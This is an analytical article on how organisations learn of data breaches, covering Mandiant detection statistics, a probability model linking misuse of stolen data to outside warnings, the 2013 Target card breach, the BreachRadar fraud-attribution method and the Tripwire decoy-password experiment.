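# Why outsiders usually notice a data breach only when the stolen data is used

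## How organisations learn they have been breached

In a data breach, someone gains unauthorised access to information that an organisation holds, and usually copies it. The information may be card numbers, passwords, medical records, engineering drawings or the model weights of an AI system, which are the numbers it learned in training. Many organisations learn of a breach from a bank, the police, a security researcher or the thief, sometimes months after the copying, and only then look for an intruder. It matters how far these warnings depend on the thief using the data, because some thieves have good reason to do nothing that anyone else can see.

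The owner of a stolen car finds an empty parking space. Copying a file leaves no such gap. A computer copies a file by reading its contents and writing the same contents somewhere else, and reading does not change the original. Afterwards the customer database still works, the drawings still open, and nobody on the staff lacks anything they need. (Ransomware is an exception, since it scrambles the victim's files, and its operators want the victim to notice.)

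Copying does leave less obvious traces, such as a log entry, a login at an odd hour or a burst of outgoing traffic. But backups and employees produce much the same traces all day, and a thief with a valid password opens files just as an employee does. Someone has to record the traces, keep them and pick out the suspicious ones. Intruders can also avoid setting off alerts, as in a case described in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google. An espionage group that Mandiant links to China broke into systems that run virtual machines. These are complete computers that exist as software, so an administrator can duplicate one much like a file. The group duplicated machines that held passwords and other secrets, then took the data from the duplicates without switching them on, which avoided the security alerts on the originals. Old traces also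 get deleted. Standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days, but intrusions with the group's backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder come back, lasted 393 days on average, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives.

### Three routes to discovery

Breaches fall into three categories according to who supplies the first evidence. In *self-detection*, the victim's own staff or tools find the breach, for example when a security product raises an alert or an employee reports something odd. In *external notification*, the victim first hears of the breach from an outside party other than the attacker, such as a police force, a security company or a business partner. In *adversary notification*, the attacker tells the victim, usually with a ransom or extortion demand.

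A case counts as external notification if an outsider alerts the victim first, even if the victim's own staff then find the cause. If a bank calls a retailer about fraud and the retailer's engineers find the malicious software that afternoon, the case is still external notification. It is also external notification if a researcher sees a thief advertising the data on a criminal forum and tells the victim. But a company that notices strange logins to its own customers' accounts has detected the breach itself, even though it did so by noticing someone using stolen data.

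Mandiant sorts its investigations in nearly the same way, calling the categories internal detection, external entity and adversary. The table compares its figures for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 dwell times (the days between an intruder's entry and discovery) come from Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*, Mandiant's summary of the previous year's report.

| First evidence came from | Share of cases, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2025 |
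|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim (self-detection) | 43% | 52% | 10 days | 9 days |
| An outsider (external notification) | 43% | 34% | 26 days | 26 days |
| The attacker (adversary notification) | 14% | 14% | 5 days | 7 days |
| All cases | 100% | 100% | 11 days | 14 days |

In 2025, slightly more than half of these victims found the intruder without help, so the claim that organisations usually learn of breaches from outsiders calls for caution. In 2011, outsiders and attackers together supplied the first evidence in 94% of Mandiant's investigations. From 2012 on, their combined share moved between 38% and 69% with no steady trend, and it exceeded half in nine of the fifteen years from 2011 to 2025. One year's improvement may not mean much. Between 2024 and 2025, self-detection rose from 41% to 60% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and from 31% to 49% in Japan and the Asia-Pacific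 region, but it slipped to half in the Americas. Swings that large within a year probably depend partly on which cases happened to reach Mandiant.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a median dwell time of 25 days for external notification in 2025, up from 11 the year before, as does Mandiant's own text. These figures appear to combine notifications from outsiders with those from attackers. For outsiders alone the median was 26 days in both years, so the figures don't show that outsiders became slower.

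Outsiders' warnings come later than the victim's own discoveries, by about two and a half weeks at the median (espionage cases, whoever finds them, have a median of 122 days). Part of the gap may be the time a thief needs to use the data and a third party needs to notice. But a gap would appear anyway, because outsiders can only be first to report the intrusions that victims haven't already found. If the victim's staff catch an intrusion on the ninth day, it won't be one that a bank reports on the thirtieth, so the cases left for outsiders have already gone unnoticed by the victim for a while.

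### What the figures leave open

The 34% figure records who gave the warning, but not what tipped that party off. A bank that traces fraud to a shop has seen stolen data in use. Police who seize a criminal's server and find a company's files on it may have seen no use at all. The same is true of a security firm that follows one group of intruders from victim to victim, or a software supplier that discovers its own break-in and warns its customers. All of these count as external notification, so the figure can't show how many of Mandiant's outside warnings began with fraud.

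The cases also cover more than data theft. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations. The rest include break-ins where the intruder gained only a foothold. The published split does not separate data theft from the other cases, and a split for data theft alone might look quite different.

These breaches all come from organisations that brought in Mandiant, and such organisations may be larger or worse hit than most. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) notes that a single vendor can speak with authority and in detail about the cases it investigated, but that a wider view also needs data from police forces, insurers and other investigators. The yearly study it summarises combines incident data from almost a hundred contributors.

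Pooling data from more contributors does not fix the most awkward omission, however, which is that the statistics leave out every breach nobody has discovered. If a thief copies a file, keeps it private and leaves no trace that anyone reads, the theft appears in none of the three rows. We would need to count such thefts to learn whether unused data goes unnoticed. The percentages therefore describe only how discovered breaches came to light, and a high rate of self-detection among them is compatible with any number of undiscovered thefts.

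### From misuse to a warning

The totals cannot settle the matter. *Downstream misuse* is any use of stolen data after it has left the victim, such as fraud, login attempts, sale, publication or a copied product. Four things must happen for this misuse to warn the victim.

1. Someone uses the data.
2. The use leaves a trace that a party other than the thief observes. Misuse that leaves such a trace is *visible misuse*.
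3. That party works out which organisation the data came from, a step called *source attribution*.
4. That party tells the victim.

Several times in 2025, Mandiant encountered intruders targeting customer records that contained contact details and orders. It also saw criminals use stolen personal information in later phone scams. If a scammer rings a customer and mentions last week's order to sound genuine, the customer has seen the data misused and can connect it to a particular shop. If the caller had known only a name and telephone number, the data could have come from many companies, and the customer probably couldn't have identified the source. Even a customer who guesses the source may never tell the shop.

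For a single possible use of the data, the chance that it ends in a warning is

q = u × v × a × n

where *u* is the chance that the use takes place, *v* the chance that a third party sees it, *a* the chance that this party attributes it to the right organisation, and *n* the chance that the victim then hears about it. Each factor is conditional on the steps before it. So *a* is the chance of correct attribution among uses that someone has seen, and hidden uses do not enter into it.

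As an invented example, say the probability is 0.9 that a thief uses the data, 0.8 that outsiders see that use, 0.7 that they can trace it, and 0.9 that they then tell the organisation. The probability that the organisation learns of the breach this way is q = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.45. If visibility (*v*) falls from 0.8 to 0.01 and the other values stay the same, q falls to about 0.006. Better attribution and more conscientious outsiders could not make up for this, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so q could not exceed 0.01.

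Still, a chance of 0.006 or even 0.001 per use need not protect the thief, since large thefts often lead to many uses. If there are *k* uses, each with the same chance q and each independent of the others, then the chance that none of them leads to a warning is (1 − q)^k, and the chance that at least one does is

Q = 1 − (1 − q)^k

For q = 0.001 and k = 5,000, this probability is about 0.99. With 50 uses it is only about 0.05, and it reaches 0.5 at roughly 700 uses. A criminal who sells thousands of records to buyers who act independently is therefore unlikely to keep the theft secret, even if most of the buyers are very discreet.

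That calculation depends heavily on the uses being independent, and they are not when one careful holder controls them all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the holder keeps all use out of sight, and a 10% chance that the holder is careless, in which case each use has a 0.01 chance of leading to a warning. The average chance per use is 0.001, the same as before. But after 5,000 uses the chance of a warning is about 0.10, compared with 0.99 for independent users. More uses will not raise it, because a careful holder keeps every use hidden. A state that ran stolen model weights only on its own computers would be a holder of this kind.

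Dependence can also work against the thief. An outsider who sees one suspicious payment may have no idea where the card number leaked, but an outsider who sees several hundred can look for what the cards have in common. Attribution then succeeds for the whole set, even though it would have failed for each payment alone. The formula understates the chance of a warning in such cases because it treats each use separately.

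### A strong claim and a weak claim

The statement that outsiders notice a breach only when someone uses the stolen data can mean that they never notice a breach unless the data is misused, or, more weakly, that misuse is one of the main ways they find out.

Let *r* be the chance that an outsider warns the victim for a reason unrelated to misuse, such as the seized server. If the two routes are independent, the total chance of external notification is 1 − (1 − Q)(1 − r). When nobody uses the data, Q is zero and the total is *r*. The strong claim is equivalent to *r* being zero. The weak claim allows *r* to be well above zero, as long as a large share of the warnings victims receive results from misuse.

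The strong claim is easier to test than the weak one. A single well-documented warning from an outsider who had seen no misuse is enough to refute it, so the warning given to the Democratic National Committee in 2015 is an important case. The weak claim is about proportions, so no single case can refute it. The card fraud that followed the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, or the sale of stolen Yahoo accounts, can show whether the chain works in practice and where it tends to fail, but not what share of all warnings it accounts for.

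The hardest evidence to interpret is a theft after which nobody saw the data in use and no outsider warned the victim. Such a case fits the view that outsiders' warnings depend on misuse of the data, but outsiders may also have missed the theft for unrelated reasons. It is informative only when compared with similar thefts in which the data did surface. Researchers can also study such a theft only if someone, often the victim's own staff, found it another way.

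## Target, 2013: banks trace card fraud to one retailer

A thief who wants money from a stolen card number usually has to make a charge that the card's issuing bank can see. Misuse should therefore give warning more reliably in card theft than in other kinds of breach. In late 2013, for example, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from Target, an American chain of general stores. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* (2015) notes that companies rarely publish detailed timelines of their breaches, but Target's executives gave dates in testimony to Congress. Target first heard of the theft from the US Justice Department. Banks also traced the fraud to Target, but the best-documented bank investigation finished some days after the department's call.

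### Thirty days from entry to warning

Target's chief financial officer told a Senate committee that the intruders appear to have got in on 12 November (Mulligan, 2014, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*). They used the login details of a contractor that serviced heating and cooling equipment. By the end of the month they had put malicious software on most of Target's tills. When a customer swiped a card, the software copied the magnetic stripe's data from the till's memory in the moment before the till encrypted it. That data is enough to make a duplicate card that works in shops.

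Target's own security tools raised several alerts, according to *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on press accounts and technical studies. Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software flagged malicious behaviour on one of its servers. On 30 November the intruders installed more software on that server to carry the card data out of the network, and a FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts. It raised more when they installed new versions around midnight on 2 December. The security team did not react, and it had not allowed the FireEye system to delete the software automatically.

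The alerts came before the intruders began sending out card data, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014). The data began to leave on 2 December, and over the next two weeks the thieves collected 11 gigabytes on a server in Russia. Their software sent data only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in the traffic of busy shopping hours.

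Target's computers log more than a billion events on an average day. Automatic tools reduce these to a few hundred for the security staff, who open dozens of cases, Mulligan testified. Some of the intruders' activity got through this filter, but the staff who reviewed it decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow-up", according to a company statement in the Star Tribune.

The case is best counted as external notification, although Target's own tools produced the first evidence. Staff dismissed the alert, so the company did not learn of the breach from it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Privacy in the Digital Age* (2015), shows that Mulligan testified under oath in February 2014 that Target had not known about the malicious software before the Justice Department's call.

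The Justice Department contacted Target on the evening of 12 December about suspicious activity on cards used in its stores. The intruders had been inside for 30 days by then, close to the 26-day median that Mandiant reports for outsiders' warnings in 2025. Target met officials from the Justice Department and the Secret Service, which investigates payment fraud, on 13 December and hired outside investigators the next day. On 15 December Target confirmed that criminals had installed software on its tills, and removed it from nearly all of them. Once the warning gave staff a reason to look, they took three days to find software that had been there for more than two weeks.

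The public found out on 18 December, when the journalist Brian Krebs reported the breach in KrebsOnSecurity (2013). Target confirmed it the next morning.

### What prompted the government's call

A Secret Service official told Congress in February 2014 that, with the investigation still open, he could not elaborate on how the government knew, according to Roll Call's *Security Secrets Create Hurdles for Lawmakers* (2014).

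*A Sneaky Path Into Target Customers’ Wallets*, a New York Times investigation by Harris, Perlroth and colleagues (2014), reports that government investigators had been tracking the criminals overseas and monitoring suspicious card activity. In December they noticed a common thread, payments at Target. The article does not separate what the tracking and the card monitoring each contributed to this discovery.

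The tracking might conceivably have been enough on its own. Noonan (2014), the Secret Service official who had testified in February, told senators in December that the agency routinely discovers breaches through its own investigations. One investigation that year led it to notify hundreds of American organisations that criminals were targeting them. But the message Target received was about suspicious activity on payment cards, so visible misuse was probably at least part of the evidence. The case fits the weak claim but cannot support the strong one, because nobody knows what the investigators would have learned if the thieves had not used the card data.

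At least one bank had also found the pattern three days before Target confirmed the breach. On 12 December, the day of the government's call, JPMorgan Chase told some card companies that fraudulent charges were showing up on cards used at Target, according to people whom Harris and colleagues interviewed. Their article does not say whether the alert reached the Justice Department before that evening, or whether the department needed it, so it does not establish that the alert led to the warning.

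### A bank buys back its own cards

Another large bank bought stolen cards online, and its fraud analyst described the purchase to Krebs, who published the story on 20 December in a second report, KrebsOnSecurity (2013). Thieves sell stolen cards through online "card shops", where a buyer can search by issuing bank, card type or expiry date and pay in virtual currency or by wire transfer. Card companies had already told the bank that many of its cards were probably among those stolen from Target. The bank's investigators then noticed one card shop advertising a new batch of more than a million cards, and they suspected that these were the Target cards.

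Staff at one bank bought back hundreds of the bank's own stolen cards from a card shop. Card shops don't disclose which merchant the cards were stolen from, but a bank can look up everywhere its customers have used them. Every card in the purchase had been used in a Target store between 27 November and 15 December. Later purchases from the same shop gave the same result.

The bank's analysis included cards used on 15 December, so it cannot have been finished until at least three days after the Justice Department's call. The bank also already suspected Target before it bought any cards. It confirmed that Target was the source and linked the cards on sale to it, but it did not discover the breach.

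Somebody had probably compared card histories earlier. Sources at two large card issuers told Krebs that investigators at first thought the theft ended on 6 December, and extended the period only in the days before his first report. The original estimate may predate the government's call, but the sources did not say who made it or when.

A small bank in New England then asked Krebs to help it do the same. It had issued more than 120,000 cards, and customers had used nearly 6,000 of them at Target during the period of the theft. Target had confirmed the breach by then, but the bank had heard nothing from the card companies, the police or its trade associations, and nobody had told it which cards were at risk. It found almost 100 of its cards on sale at $26.60 to $44.80 each and bought 20, one of which had already been cancelled. Customers had used all of the other 19 at Target between 29 November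 and 15 December.

That could hardly be a coincidence, even though Target is an enormous chain. Even on the generous assumption that half of the bank's active customers had shopped there in those weeks, the chance that 19 unrelated cards would all belong to such customers is 0.5^19, or about one in 500,000. A few of the 19 were even clearer evidence, because the bank had only just issued them and their owners had used them only at Target.

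The seller made the tracing easier by listing the Target cards under a separate code name, "Tortuga", and giving the city and postcode of the store where each card had been used. Buyers wanted the locations so they could spend in the same state as the card's owner, where a purchase looks less suspicious. He also offered refunds on cards that banks had already cancelled. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's staff, fresh cards fetch higher prices because banks have had less time to cancel them. Card thieves therefore have a strong reason to sell quickly, which also brings the fraud to the banks' attention sooner.

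### How the analysis works

The bank's investigators were looking for a *common point of purchase*, a merchant where many cards had been used before they were used in fraud. Their search was easier than usual because a seller had put the cards from one theft into a single batch. Normally a bank sees thousands of cards used in fraud, mixed together from many unrelated thefts that could have happened at any of millions of places.

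*BreachRadar* (Araujo, Almeida and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for this harder version. Most of the team worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. The method is designed for a card issuer or payment network that can see most of the purchases made with a set of cards and knows which cards have been used fraudulently. It starts from a mathematical graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a card or a merchant, and a line joins a card to each merchant where someone used it. The "merchant" can be a whole company, a single shop or one payment terminal during one week.

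Counting the defrauded cards at each merchant mostly finds big merchants. A national supermarket chain has so many customers that many of them will later suffer fraud even if the chain was never breached. Dividing the count by the total number of cards used at each merchant favors small merchants instead. A kiosk with six customers, three of whom had fraud, gets a rate of 50% and goes to the top of the list, although three cases could easily be chance.

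BreachRadar deals with both problems by means of blame. Thieves have probably stolen a given card at only one place, so each defrauded card carries one unit of blame, which the method divides among the merchants where someone used that card. At first it divides the unit equally. It then gives each merchant a score, which is an estimate of the probability that thieves compromised it:

θ = (z + α) / (N + α + β)

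Here *z* is the total blame on the merchant, and *N* is the number of cards used there, with or without fraud. The constants α and β act like imaginary customers, α with fraud and β without. Before any evidence comes in, a merchant's score is α/(α + β), called the prior. The constants also determine how much evidence it takes to move the score away from the prior.

Next, the method divides the blame again, this time in proportion to the merchants' scores. If a card has been used at merchants with scores θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the first merchant's share of the card's blame is θ₁/(θ₁ + θ₂ + …). The method then calculates new scores from these shares and repeats both steps until the scores stop changing.

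In a hypothetical case, 200 defrauded cards have all been used at both a shop that has served 600 cards and a supermarket that has served 20,000. The prior is 0.01, from α = 1 and β = 99. A simple count gives each merchant 200 defrauded cards. In the first round, each merchant receives half of the blame, or 100 units, so the shop scores 101/700, about 0.144, and the supermarket 101/20,100, about 0.005. The shop's share of the blame therefore rises to about 97% in the second round and more than 99% in the third, and it ends up with practically all 200 units.

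The next table uses the same α and β and assumes that all the blame from each defrauded card falls on the merchant shown.

| Defrauded cards | All cards used there | Simple ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | 0.33 | 201/700 = 0.287 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 4/106 = 0.038 |
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 1/700 = 0.0014 |

The first merchant now ranks far above the second, although its simple ratio is lower, because 200 cases are much stronger evidence than three.

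The third merchant's score is about a seventh of the prior, so the merchant ranks as safer than one with no data. But the score would be the same if thieves had copied all 600 cards there and never used one. If they had copied 6,000 cards and used none, the score would drop to 0.00016, so a larger theft would make the merchant look even safer. Better software can't fix this, because the method works from where people used their cards and which cards suffered fraud, and a theft that nobody exploits changes neither.

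### How much fraud the method needs

Araujo and colleagues ran BreachRadar on two sets of real payment records. Each covered more than a year and contained over a billion transactions, 400,000 cards and 2 million fraudulent transactions. They treated each terminal in each week as a separate location and discarded any location with fewer than five defrauded cards. This cutoff would have excluded both the merchant with three cases and the silent theft. At least 1.5 million locations remained in each set. For the prior, they used α = 0.2 and β = 15, and other values made no significant difference.

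No complete list exists of the merchants that thieves have compromised, so the team tested BreachRadar on planted cases. They chose locations in the real records, labeled them compromised, and marked cards used there as defrauded with a fixed probability. At a probability of 10%, precision and recall both exceeded 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten of the locations the method flagged were planted ones, and it found more than nine in ten of those it should have found. BreachRadar clearly outperformed four other methods, including the simple ratio.

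The team then made the test harder by doubling the number of defrauded cards, adding random ones unconnected to the planted locations. At the same 10%, the method could still find about 75% of the planted locations, but half of the locations it flagged were false alarms. Real records presumably fall between the two tests, since some fraud has causes that no purchase history would reveal.

Ten per cent is also more fraud than a major breach usually causes. Visa's representative told a Senate hearing in 2014 that the company usually sees fraud on 2% to 5% of its cards after a major breach, and had seen much less than that so far after Target's, according to Digital Transactions. Banks cancel some stolen cards in time and block charges on others, and thieves never try the rest. With α = 1 and β = 99, a merchant that lost 100,000 cards, of which 2% later suffered fraud, would score 0.02. That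 is higher than the scores of honest merchants of that size, which would be close to zero, but well below the 0.10 at which the team proposed cancelling customers' cards.

The method found real breaches, including one at Schnucks, a supermarket chain that lost 2.4 million card numbers, and others at vending machines where as many as 80% of the cards had suffered fraud. Some did not reach the news until more than six months after the records ended. The team estimated that cancelling every card used at a location scoring above 0.10 would have saved over $2 million in six weeks, even at $10 per replacement card. Only 17% of the cancelled cards would otherwise have suffered fraud, but replacing a card costs so little that an issuer can save money even when most cancellations are unnecessary.

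### Why the method suits cards

Patrycia Miller, who ran a dog day care business near Target's headquarters, looked at her American Express bill more than a week before the breach became public. Harris and colleagues report that she found a $1,291.58 plane ticket from Lagos and a dating-site subscription. American Express refunded the money and sent new cards. Miller shopped at Target a couple of times a week, but she did not learn where the thieves had got her number until Target announced the breach. An issuer can compare thousands of such bills, and the card number links each fraudulent charge to the cardholder's other purchases.

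Issuers also have a financial reason to trace fraud to its source. In 2011 they bore 60% of losses from debit card fraud in the United States, while merchants bore 38% and cardholders 2%, according to Federal Reserve figures that a senator quoted at the February hearing. Customers help by disputing charges they don't recognise, which tells the issuer which cards to compare. Issuers can do all this without cooperation from the merchant that lost the data.

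Tracing fraud through purchase histories doesn't depend on the magnetic stripe either. Chips make cards much harder to duplicate, but a Symantec security executive told the same hearing that some fraud in Europe moved to online shopping after banks introduced chips. Online purchases also leave a history, and two of the breached merchants that BreachRadar identified were online retailers.

The luxury retailer Neiman Marcus received a warning five days after Target did, and its case shows more clearly what card companies can do alone. Its chief information officer, Michael Kingston, testified at the February hearing that on 17 December the company that processed its card payments passed on a message from MasterCard. MasterCard's fraud systems had found 122 fraudulently used card numbers that had all been used earlier at Neiman Marcus. Two firms of investigators then searched the retailer's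 network but didn't find the malicious software until the start of January. It had collected card data in 77 of the 85 stores between July and October. MasterCard had therefore traced the theft to the right company two weeks before specialists found it from the inside, even though the specialists knew there was probably something to find.

The software had access to at most 1.1 million card numbers, so those 122 were about one in 9,000. A rate that low would not have stood out in the simple formula above if it had treated the whole chain as one merchant. Fraud on so few cards was still enough to reveal the theft, presumably because MasterCard looked for a narrower pattern, such as purchases in particular stores or weeks, or compared the fraud with its usual level.

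The intruders also copied the names, postal addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of up to 70 million Target customers. Banks could not trace this data to Target as they had traced the cards, because many companies hold the same details and using them does not send a charge to a card issuer. Target discovered this second theft on 9 January, four weeks after the Justice Department's call, while investigators were still examining its network because of the card theft.

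## Tripwire, 2014–2017: an experiment that detected breaches through reused passwords

Unlike a stolen card number, a stolen password has no purchase history that could show where thieves copied it. A login shows that somebody knows the password, but its owner may have used it at a dozen sites, any of which could have leaked it. Four computer scientists at the University of California San Diego got around this problem by using thousands of decoy passwords and giving each to only one website.

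### Credential stuffing

In *credential stuffing*, an attacker takes usernames and passwords stolen from one service and tries them on others, usually with automated software. It works because people reuse passwords. Akamai, which delivers web content for other businesses, estimated that it saw 30 billion such attempts in 2018. Wang and Reiter (2019), who cite this estimate in *Detecting Stuffing of a User's Credentials at Her Own Accounts*, caution that companies selling defences may exaggerate the problem.

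Outsiders sometimes see the results of credential stuffing. The Record's *New York OAG monitors hacking forums, notifies 17 companies of security breaches* reports that staff of New York's attorney general spent months watching online communities devoted to it. They found thousands of posts containing logins that attackers had already tested. The office collected more than 1.1 million of these logins and alerted the 17 companies whose customers they belonged to. The companies had not known about most of the attacks, according to the attorney general's announcement, which the blogger Dissent (2022) republished in *New York Attorney General James Alerts 17 Companies to “Credential Stuffing” Cyberattacks*.

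Outsiders saw the misuse and notified the companies where the stolen passwords worked. The posts did not show where thieves had first stolen the passwords, so the sites that leaked them may not have learned of the theft.

### A password that only one site holds

The San Diego team of Joe DeBlasio, Stefan Savage, Geoffrey Voelker and Alex Snoeren called their system Tripwire. The fullest account of it is DeBlasio's doctoral dissertation, *Countering financially-motivated malicious actors on the Internet* (2018).

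Tripwire relied on *honey accounts*, decoy accounts with no real user, so any login to one showed that someone had its password. The accounts were mailboxes created by a large email provider, which the team has never named. Each belonged to an invented person with a name, an American postal address, a phone number and an email address like "ArguableGem8317". An automated browser then registered that person at a website with the mailbox's email address and password. The team used neither anywhere else, and the provider reported every successful login to the mailboxes.

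A thief who copies the website's user database finds an email address next to a password, and has good reason to try the password on the mailbox, because whoever controls a mailbox can often reset the passwords of its owner's other accounts. If the login works, no analysis is needed to tell which website the password was stolen from, because only one website ever had it.

The password could also have leaked from the email provider or from the researchers. To check for this, the team kept more than 100,000 other mailboxes that they never registered at any website, and stored their passwords with those of the registered ones. Strangers logged in to 30 of the registered mailboxes and none of the unregistered ones. Fewer than one in ten of all the mailboxes were registered, so if a thief had stolen the complete list and tried 30 at random, the chance that all 30 were registered would be below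 0.1^30.

The passwords also helped show how each site stored them. A careful site keeps only a *hash* of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to perform but very hard to reverse. Someone who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. The team therefore registered two accounts at each site where possible, one with an easy password of a seven-letter word and a digit ("Website1") and one with ten random letters and digits. Guessing software soon finds the easy password but should never find the random one.

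If strangers got into both mailboxes, the site had probably stored its passwords as plain text or with a very weak hash, or the intruder had captured them before the site hashed them. If they got into only the one with the easy password, the site had probably hashed its passwords at least well enough to protect the hard ones.

### Nineteen breaches, three with any outside sign

Between July 2014 and July 2016, the software tried to register at 33,634 sites, mostly taken from popularity rankings. It failed at the great majority, often because a site was not in English or did not offer accounts. The team tried to log in to a sample of the accounts and estimated from the results that the software had created about 3,660 accounts on some 2,300 sites.

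By February 2017, strangers had logged in to mailboxes linked to 19 of these sites. They had the hard password for ten sites and only the easy one for eight. The remaining site had only an account with an easy password. The largest of the 19 belonged to an American start-up with more than 45 million active customers.

Nineteen breached sites out of 2,300 is about 0.8%. In UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Develop Simple Tool to Detect Website Data Breach* (2017), DeBlasio extrapolates this rate to tens of millions of breached websites a year. That seems too bold, since the sample consisted of fairly popular English-language sites with user accounts, and many of the world's billion or so websites have no passwords to steal.

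Only three of the 19 breaches had left any sign that outsiders could find. Some users of one site, a start-up, had complained on Twitter about hijacked accounts, and a publication had covered the story, but the company denied that anything was wrong. Someone had posted what they said was a link to the user database of the second, a pornography site. The third, the Bitcoin forum bitcointalk.org, had publicly acknowledged a breach in May 2015, and its database reportedly went on sale the following year.

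The team also gave the usernames from 15 of the sites to several threat-intelligence companies, which collect stolen data that circulates among criminals, and to online services with their own large collections of such data. None found evidence of a breach. Anyone who watched only for stolen accounts being sold, as some of Yahoo's were, would have missed nearly all of these thefts, even though somebody was using the data.

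The misuse was also hard to notice. The provider shut down seven mailboxes for sending spam, but in most of the others the intruders kept coming back to read the mail. DeBlasio suspects they were waiting for something valuable, such as a message from a bank. Real customers might not have noticed for months. The email provider could see the logins, but a login with the right password looks much like any other, and without a decoy account the provider can't link it to the website the password was stolen from.

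### What the sites did with the warning

The team wrote to 18 of the 19 sites in September and November 2016, leaving out the forum, whose breach was already public. They used every contact address they could find, but the operators of 11 sites never answered. One site had no working mail server, and another forwarded its mail to an expired domain that a squatter had bought. The operators of the other seven sites replied (DeBlasio counts six replies, because one company owned two of the sites). The warning is therefore known to have reached only 7 of the 18 sites, although the team had clear evidence and wanted nothing in return.

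The start-up's head of security answered the warning within ten minutes. The company hired outside investigators, who found no trace of a break-in, but nobody at the company could otherwise explain the logins. The company also complained that the warning was late. The logins dated from July 2015, about 14 months earlier, and the delay was partly due to the email provider handing over its records only occasionally. If the investigators keep statistics, they presumably didn't count this case as a breach.

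The pornography site's owner had dismissed his system administrators the year before and was running the site himself. He wrote that it had stored passwords in plain text until he took over, and that he was "not planning to say anything at the moment". The owner of a news-feed site found faulty database code and promised to make users choose new passwords, but had not done so when DeBlasio reported the results.

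Only one owner confirmed a breach. He ran a file-sharing site, and had discovered in January 2016 that someone had downloaded his database when that person used it to launch a copy of the site. Tripwire's evidence showed him that somebody had exploited the same weakness in 2015, which he had not suspected. He suggested that another thief "could have our db but use it in private". If he was right, two thieves had taken much the same data, and he had noticed only the one who used it to open a rival site. He also said the site had used an old, weak hash, which would explain why strangers had got into the mailbox with the easy password but not the one with the hard password.

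None of the operators had told their users. The owner of the file-sharing site thought there was no need, since the theft had already become public when the copy appeared. For the others, the warning was awkward to act on because it showed that someone had stolen passwords but not how. The theft could have happened at any time between the registration and the first login, which in one case were more than 18 months apart. A company that cannot find the vulnerability cannot assure its customers that it has fixed it, and admitting a breach can be expensive.

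Tripwire had detected the breaches and identified the breached sites, but nobody, including the researchers, told the users that criminals had their passwords. The researchers kept the sites' names secret because the sites had never agreed to take part, and Snoeren said that naming the sites would expose them to legal and financial harm.

### Fifty known breaches that it missed

DeBlasio also looked at 50 recent breaches from a public list. Tripwire had missed all of them because the team had no working account at any of the sites.

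| Why there was no account | Breaches |
|---|---|
| The site ranked too low to be in the sample | 22 |
| The software failed, for example at a multi-page form or a test for robots | 14 |
| The site was not in English | 7 |
| The site required payment or did not let people register online | 6 |
| The site did not accept such a long email address | 1 |

The list shows that Tripwire's coverage was poor, but it is little help in judging how well Tripwire works at sites where it has an account. Tripwire detected 19 breaches at about 2,300 sites. Its detection rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many breaches took place at those sites. Some of the roughly 2,280 sites that produced no logins had presumably lost their passwords to thieves who never tried them on a mailbox.

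### Profit against concealment

The experiment rests on an economic argument. A thief who wants to make money has reason to keep a breach secret, because users who learn of it change their passwords and the stolen ones lose their value. But the passwords bring in no money until someone uses them. Criminals sell stolen logins in bulk for less than a penny each, so they need to use or sell a great many. DeBlasio argues that profit and concealment therefore conflict, and that defenders should look for misuse in places a thief can avoid only by giving up revenue.

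A thief who knew about Tripwire could avoid detection by not trying any mailboxes at the participating email provider. But the provider's name is secret, so the thief would have to avoid all the big providers, which probably means most of the accounts in a stolen database. The thief could also test only a sample. If a site has two decoys and the thief tries a random fraction *s* of the mailboxes, the chance of missing both decoys is (1 − s)². That is 98% for a sample of 1%, 25% for half the mailboxes, and zero for all of them. A small sample is enough to show a buyer roughly what share of the passwords work, but the buyer will want to try the rest, so selling the data may only delay detection.

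The argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it against thieves who knew what to look for. Nothing like Tripwire had existed before, so the thieves in the experiment had no reason to avoid it. In some cases they could have done so easily. A thief with a site's registration records could have picked out the decoy accounts, because they were registered from internet addresses that visibly belonged to the university. A thief could also try the passwords on social networks instead of mailboxes, which would sacrifice only some income. Hiding would become harder if more services planted decoys. The team had no plans to continue the work, but Snoeren hoped that email providers would take it up.

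A bigger weakness is that not every thief wants money. DeBlasio writes that state-sponsored attackers can spend heavily on avoiding detection and "may lack the constraints that other attackers may work under". He concedes that his approach offers no guidance against attackers without a financial motive. This limit depends more on an attacker's motive than on whether they work for a state. DeBlasio's examples of state-sponsored attackers include North Korean hackers who may have stolen $81 million from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and a state that steals for money has to turn what it steals into income, as other thieves do.

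A spy may want only one official's mail. Suppose a site has a million users, two of them decoys, and a spy tries the passwords of ten people. Even if the spy chose them at random, the chance of hitting a decoy would be about 20 in a million, and a spy who picks targets by name is even less likely to choose an invented person. The spy also loses nothing by ignoring the other 999,990 accounts, so he doesn't have to choose between profit and concealment. Tripwire can therefore reveal thieves who exploit passwords in bulk, but the absence of an alert is hardly any evidence against espionage. Decoys for AI models would have a similar weakness if a thief used the stolen weights only in private.

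### Honeywords: decoys inside the site's own database

A website can also detect its own breach by planting decoys in its password database, which reveal a thief who logs in with one. The simplest way is to add a few fake users, but Juels and Rivest (2013) point out in *Honeywords* that a thief may be able to tell invented usernames from real ones. They proposed instead that a site store false passwords, called honeywords, beside each user's real one.

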